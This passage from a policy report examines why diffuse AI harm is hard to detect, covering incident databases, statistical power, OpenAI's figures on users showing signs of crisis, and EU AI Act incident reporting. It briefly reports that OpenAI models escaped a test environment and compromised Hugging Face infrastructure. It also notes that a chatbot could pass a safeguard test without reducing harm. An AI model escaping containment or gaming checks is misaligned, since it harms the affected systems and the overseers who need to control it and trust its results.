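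The researchers started from a list of 23 types that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had compiled from published frameworks. Those frameworks describe what organizations should plan, so they had no separate type for a lawsuit, a regulator's order or a flat denial. The researchers added nine types, at least one of which appears in 77% to 81% of the classified entries, depending on the database.

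| Reported response | Share of classified entries, across the three databases |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5% to 44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1% to 42.8% |
| Restriction of the system or its use | 19.5% to 25.2% |
| Compensation or market measures | 12.6% to 15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3% to 4.4% |

Restrictions are therefore fairly common, though less common than legal action or investigations. The percentages exclude entries with no reported response. Counting all 9,705 entries lowers the share with a restriction to between 14% and 18%, although some of the excluded articles did not describe an incident.

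Two people labelled 300 entries without seeing the model's labels. The agreement score is the number of labels two sets share divided by the number of different labels in the two sets combined. The two people scored 0.66 against each other, and the model scored 0.76 and 0.81 against them. The model was therefore about as consistent as a person, but all three worked from the names of the types without their definitions, so they could agree on a label and still misapply it. Separately, another language model judged 87% of a sample of the extracted statements to be faithful to the articles.

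The study's examples include both wrongly applied and missing restriction labels. An entry about ChatGPT falsely claiming that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his sons has the label, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of a different product, a news summary tool. Neither of the two entries about the news site CNET has the label, although CNET's owner paused its AI-written articles after factual errors came to light.

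The category is also broader than regulators' restrictions on robotaxis and includes OpenAI's decision to have ChatGPT remind people to take breaks. Announced plans count as well as completed ones, and the same incident can appear in more than one database. News coverage probably inflates the share of lawsuits and official orders, because a company can change a filter or retrain a model without telling anyone. The true share of incidents that lead to some restriction could therefore be higher than the table suggests, but many of the unreported restrictions would be small.

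The study does not measure whether any of these responses reduced harm. It also shows that the penalty often falls on the user while the system stays unchanged. In five entries about lawyers who filed court cases invented by AI tools, judges imposed fines or other sanctions, and none of the entries reports a restriction on the tools. Placing responsibility on the user is defensible when a professional has a duty to check the work, but harder to defend when the user is a 16-year-old to whom ChatGPT allegedly gave details of suicide methods. After his death, his parents sued OpenAI, and the company said it was working on stronger protections for teenagers.

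## 2021 to 2026: measuring harm that is spread over many people

The parents who sued OpenAI could point to what ChatGPT had allegedly told their son. A chatbot could also do harm without leaving such evidence, for instance by making a serious illness slightly more likely in millions of users. Diffuse harm is spread so thinly over many people, or over so long a time, that no single case proves the system caused it. California restricted Cruise and Waymo after particular incidents that it could investigate, but diffuse harm may never produce such an incident.

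*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. If a biased facial recognition system leads the police to the wrong person, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to everyone in the same position. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everybody shares, such as living in a country that treats its citizens equally, so it also affects people whose faces the system never scans.

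A regulator can in principle measure collective harm by counting cases, but weakened trust in the courts doesn't produce separate cases to count. Smuha suggests breaking interests like the rule of law into measurable parts, as the World Justice Project's index does. Such an index might show that courts are getting worse, but it would be hard to tell how much of the decline was due to AI.

### Why the cases don't stand out

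Harm can be very hard to detect even when the cases can be counted. Suppose 10 in 100,000 people develop an illness each year, and a product with 100 million users raises each user's risk by 1%. The number of users who fall ill each year would rise from 10,000 to 10,100.

Nothing about the 10,100 patients shows which 100 the product harmed. For any one of them, the chance that it was responsible is 100 ÷ 10,100, or about 1%. More generally, if a product multiplies the risk by R and only adds cases:

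share of users' cases caused by the product = (R − 1) ÷ R

This share exceeds 50% only if R is above 2. A court that asks whether the product probably caused a particular illness would therefore rule against all 10,100 patients, although 100 of them would be well if they had not used the product. Chat records can make an individual case much stronger than the average, but many people have none. Smuha adds that a person may consider the harm too small to justify the cost of a challenge.

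The high background rate also makes the total harm hard to detect. If cases occur independently, a yearly count that averages 10,000 has a standard deviation of √10,000, or 100. Even if the product were harmless, there would therefore be 10,100 cases or more in about one year out of six. This assumes the regulator knows the background rate exactly, but a hard winter or a new diagnostic test could easily change it by more than 1%.

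Without exposure figures, a regulator can also miss a large effect in a small group. Suppose the whole added risk falls on 1 million heavy users. They would have 200 cases instead of the expected 100, a difference of ten standard deviations. Anyone with separate figures for heavy users would notice the increase, but the national total would be an unremarkable 10,100.

Delay makes the cause harder to trace. If the illness takes three years to develop, the company may have replaced its model several times before the cases appear, and restricting the current model might accomplish nothing.

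People also use several systems at once. If the same 100 million people used ten products that each raised the risk by 1%, they would have about 1,000 more cases a year, yet each company could correctly say that its contribution was within normal variation. Smuha calls this a problem of "many hands", which can arise among the components of a system, the staff of an organization and the organizations that use the same technology.

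Finally, victims may not know that AI was involved. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software sorted the applications, so she has no reason to complain about it. Bus passengers stuck behind a robotaxi, by contrast, can see it, and California can now count such blockages from companies' immobilization reports, even though each may delay a passenger by only a few minutes.

### What a comparison group can show

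A comparison group largely solves the problem of the unknown background rate. Suppose the company randomly picks half of the 100 million people to receive the product later. A hard winter affects both halves, so it mostly cancels out when the regulator compares them.

Chance variation remains. If the comparison group has C cases and the product raises the risk by a fraction x, the expected difference between the groups is xC, and its standard deviation is about √(2C). For an 80% chance of detecting the rise with an ordinary 5% significance test, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard deviations, which gives:

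cases needed in the comparison group ≈ 15.7 ÷ x²

| Rise in risk | Cases needed in the comparison group | Time with 50 million people in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 157,000 | 31 years |
| 5% | 6,300 | 15 months |
| 10% | 1,600 | 4 months |
| 20% | 390 | 4 weeks |

So even a perfect experiment on 100 million people could not detect the 1% rise in time to be useful, though it would detect a 10% rise fairly quickly. A sequential test like the one for robotaxi crashes would shorten the average wait somewhat, but it would not cut the wait from decades to months.

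Counting a more common outcome shortens the wait far more. If emergency visits are 100 times as common as the illness and also rise by 1%, the wait falls from 31 years to about four months. The regulator would then need evidence that more emergency visits mean more illness, much as it needs evidence that hard braking predicts crashes.

A company that won't select people at random can release the product region by region. If the illness rises in each region soon after the product arrives, coincidence is a less plausible explanation than after a single national launch. If half the population gets the product six months later than the rest, a 10% rise would produce about 2,750 cases in the regions with the product and 2,500 in the others during those months, a difference of roughly 3.5 standard deviations.

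That figure is optimistic because regions differ in ways that individual randomization would even out. Companies may also launch first where they expect the most customers, and those places may have different health trends. Some people in the waiting regions would use the product anyway, as some Italians did when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. And a six-month head start would be too short to detect an effect on an illness that takes three years to develop.

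### What incident databases miss

Much of the public evidence on AI harm comes from databases of individual incidents, which depend heavily on the news. Their totals vary greatly with how they collect entries. Of the 9,705 entries that Popchanovska and colleagues studied, 7,027 came from a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and only 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. The OECD's monitor automatically searches the web for news reports, while the AI Incident Database relies on public submissions. A rise in either total could reflect more harm from AI or more news coverage of it.

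These databases suit events with a date and an identifiable victim. A newspaper can report that a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous advice, but it can't attribute a particular illness to a product when nobody knows which of 10,100 illnesses the product caused. Diffuse harm usually reaches the news only after someone has analyzed the data.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, add that independent databases often lack both the detail needed to learn from an incident and the support of industry and government. Eight of the nine American industries they examined had incident reporting systems beyond independent databases.

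Pesticide reporting is the closest model for diffuse harm, because pesticides can injure both the people who spray them and people far down the supply chain. Farm workers, poison control centers, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and most state governments all help report harm. A similar network for chatbots could include families, schools and crisis lines.

Collecting reports from more sources uncovers more incidents. According to a study that Wei and Heim cite, American reporting systems captured an estimated 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports. An airline can find the damage on the plane, but a doctor who treats a patient for mania may not think to ask about chatbots. A wide network of reporting sources would therefore be better at discovering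 new kinds of harm than at measuring how common they are.

Using the reports to trigger restrictions could also discourage reporting. Wei and Heim found that few systems both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible, because people report less freely when a report can lead to a penalty. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. A regulator could then learn from confidential reports but would need other evidence to justify a restriction.

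### Over a million users a week

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published unusually detailed figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, a post about changes it had made to ChatGPT with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. The percentages below appear in The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025). The numbers of people are calculated assuming 800 million weekly users, the round figure in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

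| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |

These figures measure how many users show the signs, not whether ChatGPT caused any of them. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is free and available at any hour, and some may feel better afterward. The 1.2 million could include people whom ChatGPT harmed, helped or didn't affect. If the company improved its replies and more people in distress came to rely on them, the percentage would rise even though the product had become safer.

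Measurement error could also be large compared with such small percentages. TechBriefly reported that OpenAI called these conversations difficult to measure. If the true share were 0.05%, a detector that caught every real case but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other users would flag 0.15% of users.

The estimates are more useful as a measure of exposure, because they show how many vulnerable people use the system. If 1% of the 1.2 million received a harmful reply in a week, that would be 12,000 people. A regulator should therefore also ask how often the replies are bad. The Star reports that experts found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. But a drop of half could be from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%, so a regulator would need the actual rate to estimate how many people still get a bad answer.

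### Coding 480 incidents against the rules

Another approach is to look for the safeguards that should have caught the harm. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removed deliberate misuse, scams, misinformation and copyright disputes, which left 480. They then used automated keyword searches and the database's own labels to check each incident against the EU AI Act, the EU's general privacy law and a voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards agency.

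| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires | 77.1% of incidents |
| No evidence of a serious-incident report | 82.9% of incidents where the rule was relevant |
| Some recall, suspension or removal of the system | 57.5% of incidents |
| Too little evidence to judge compliance with privacy law | 92.2% of the 219 incidents it covered |

Companies detected 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts brought the other 456 to light. The study rated 87.5% of the 24 as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the rest.

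That contrast is weaker than it looks because Mumtaz and colleagues counted how an incident came to light as one of their indicators of monitoring, so incidents that companies found themselves were bound to score better. They also acknowledge that 24 is a small sample and that problems a company finds and fixes quietly rarely enter the database. The 95% share for outsiders is therefore probably too high for AI failures in general.

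The study's "non-compliant" label isn't a legal finding either. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not apply to these incidents, and a company may have monitored its system without any journalist mentioning it. The authors propose checking the automated coding against expert judgments. That check is clearly needed, because the study's figure for recalls and suspensions is more than twice the share of entries in which Popchanovska and colleagues found a restriction. The samples and categories differ, but a keyword search can also match an article in which someone merely demands a shutdown.

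Even with these flaws, the study points to a serious problem in detecting diffuse harm. Without the company's data, outsiders can seldom find a 5% rise in a common illness, though they can find a wrongful arrest or a dangerous answer because somebody experiences it. Diffuse harms therefore most need internal monitoring, because outsiders are unlikely to catch them if the company doesn't.

### What Europe counts as a serious incident

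The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out the reporting deadlines for high-risk systems. A separate duty covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists its deadlines. All of them are upper limits, and a company can start with an incomplete report.

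| Event | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

The high-risk duty will have little effect before December 2027 because the July 2026 amendments (summarized in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) also postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk. The duty for general-purpose models has already applied to at least one incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act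 Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). The incident had a date and a known victim, so it was far easier to report than a small rise in depression would be.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines indirect causes broadly for high-risk systems. If software misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it and chooses the wrong treatment, the company has to report the patient's injury. The same applies when a lender refuses a loan because of a faulty credit score. Serious psychological illness counts as harm to health if it keeps a person from significant activities of daily life.

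But an indirect cause is different from a small increase in risk. An investigator can follow each step from scan to injury. In the example of the 10,100 patients, nobody could show which patients the product had harmed, even if it acted directly. Under the draft, harm counts if it would not have occurred without the malfunction, or if there is a reasonable likelihood or probability that it would not have. If that means more likely than not, a product has to double the risk before an average case qualifies. A lower standard would catch more diffuse harm, but at a threshold of 1% the company would have to report all 10,100 cases to include the 100 that the product caused.

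The draft handles discrimination better. It makes infringements of fundamental rights reportable only when the interference is significant and large-scale, such as when a credit system excludes people from certain neighborhoods. A regulator can show such exclusion with statistics, without proving why the system rejected any particular person. Widespread infringement, a breach of EU law that harms shared interests in several member states, is the category closest to Smuha's societal harm. The draft's examples of such interests include public health and the functioning of democratic institutions, but the event must also meet the definition of a serious incident.

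The reporting deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident. That moment is clear enough after a death, but a company learns of a higher illness rate only if it does the analysis. Without that analysis it may never have anything to report, so companies first need a duty to monitor for such harm.

Collecting incident reports centrally would also help. If 27 national authorities each received four similar reports, each might miss a pattern that would be obvious in all 108. Orrick notes that under the July amendments, the AI Office will receive the serious-incident reports for systems it alone supervises, including systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

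### Proposed remedies

**Signal detection from drug safety.** Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects and look for combinations of drug and illness that occur unusually often. They can do this without knowing how many people take the drug. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose 60 of 2,000 reports about a chatbot mention mania, compared with 500 of 50,000 reports about other apps:

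ratio = (60 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (500 ÷ 50,000) = 3

A ratio of 3 would justify a closer look. But if a television program prompted another 60 people to report mania, the ratio would rise to 5.8 without any change in the harm. The method is good at finding rare or striking effects but almost useless for detecting a 1% rise in a common illness. It also depends on someone suspecting the product, and while a patient usually knows which pills she took, a user may not know which model answered her or whether a person did.

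Regulators could require companies to report exposure data, such as active users and hours of use, by age group, region and model version. These data would show whether complaints are rising only because the number of users is. For hiring software, companies would have to count the applicants assessed, since the employer is the user but the applicants bear the harm. Some of the most important figures would have to come from the companies that build apps on a developer's models.

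Exposure data can't establish cause by themselves. If regions with more chatbot use also had more depression, the reason might be that lonely people use chatbots more. Detailed usage data would also make it easier to identify individuals, particularly in small groups.

Independent researchers could link chat logs to health records, with users' consent, and check whether changes in use came before changes in health. The order of events would help separate a chatbot's effect from any distress that led someone to use it. But people who agree to share private conversations may differ from those who refuse, and a company that chooses the researchers or the data can influence the result.

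Smuha proposes a broader right based on environmental law. Members of the public can ask European authorities for environmental information without showing that pollution has harmed them. She would extend such rights to AI systems that public bodies use, including those they buy from private companies. She would also have a public agency monitor AI's effects on society and says it could publish trends that no individual could discover. The agency would still need data from private companies, which a right to government information doesn't provide.

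A company could run a randomized holdout, keeping a new feature from a random group of users for several months. This would give the best evidence of whether the feature causes harm, but the group would have to be large. If the company withheld it from only 1% of the 100 million people in the example, the comparison group would average 100 cases a year, enough to detect a rise of about 30% or more.

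Rival products weaken the test further. Suppose half the people in a trial don't get the feature, and 40% of them use a competitor's version with the same effect. A true 5% rise would then look like 3%, and the time needed to detect it would grow from 15 months to about three and a half years. Withholding a feature that prevents suicides would also lead to deaths, so the company would need a rule for ending the trial early. A holdout also can't measure a harm that reaches everyone, such as a distorted election, because people without the feature would live under the same government.

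A regulator could also limit a product because the company lacks a required safeguard, without proving that anyone has been harmed. For instance, it could limit a chatbot's long conversations with minors until the chatbot had a working age check and reliably directed users in crisis to human help. The EU's ban on AI systems that make intimate images partly works this way, since it covers general systems without adequate safeguards.

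Safeguards are much faster to measure than illness. If an older model gives bad replies to 10% of test conversations about suicide and a newer one to 5%, about 430 conversations with each are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. But companies could pass the test without reducing harm. A chatbot could end every difficult conversation with a phone number, for example, and some users might then stop talking to anyone. The regulator would need to combine the requirement with holdouts or researcher access to learn whether the safeguard works, and be willing to drop the requirement if it doesn't.

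### When nobody reports an incident

A company under restriction will point to months without an incident as a reason to lift it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers this weak evidence. The paper concerns international limits on the computing power used to train models, but its main argument applies to any restricted product. A good record under a restriction doesn't show that the product would be safe without it. If Waymo's driverless cars are barred from freeways in California and go a year without entering a closed freeway lane, that record is not a reason to lift the ban.

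Finke also warns that someone who wants the limits to stay could deliberately cause incidents. When harm is spread over many people, it is easier to do the opposite and keep incidents off the record, because a company can do this by not looking for them. Suppose a product harms 100 people, and each case has a 1% chance of being linked to the product and reported. The chance of no reports is 0.99^100, or 37%.

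Finke rates the absence of incidents as easy to verify, which is reasonable for explosions or cyberattacks but not for effects that nobody can see in individual cases. Even if a complete count in the earlier example found exactly 10,000 users ill, the number expected without the product, the 95% upper bound would still be about 165 additional cases a year.

A better exit condition would state the smallest rise in risk that the regulator considers unacceptable and require a study large enough to detect it. To detect a 10% rise in that illness, the study would have to follow 50 million people with the product and 50 million without it for about four months. Few products have that many users, so the regulator would usually have to measure a more common outcome or accept a less certain answer.
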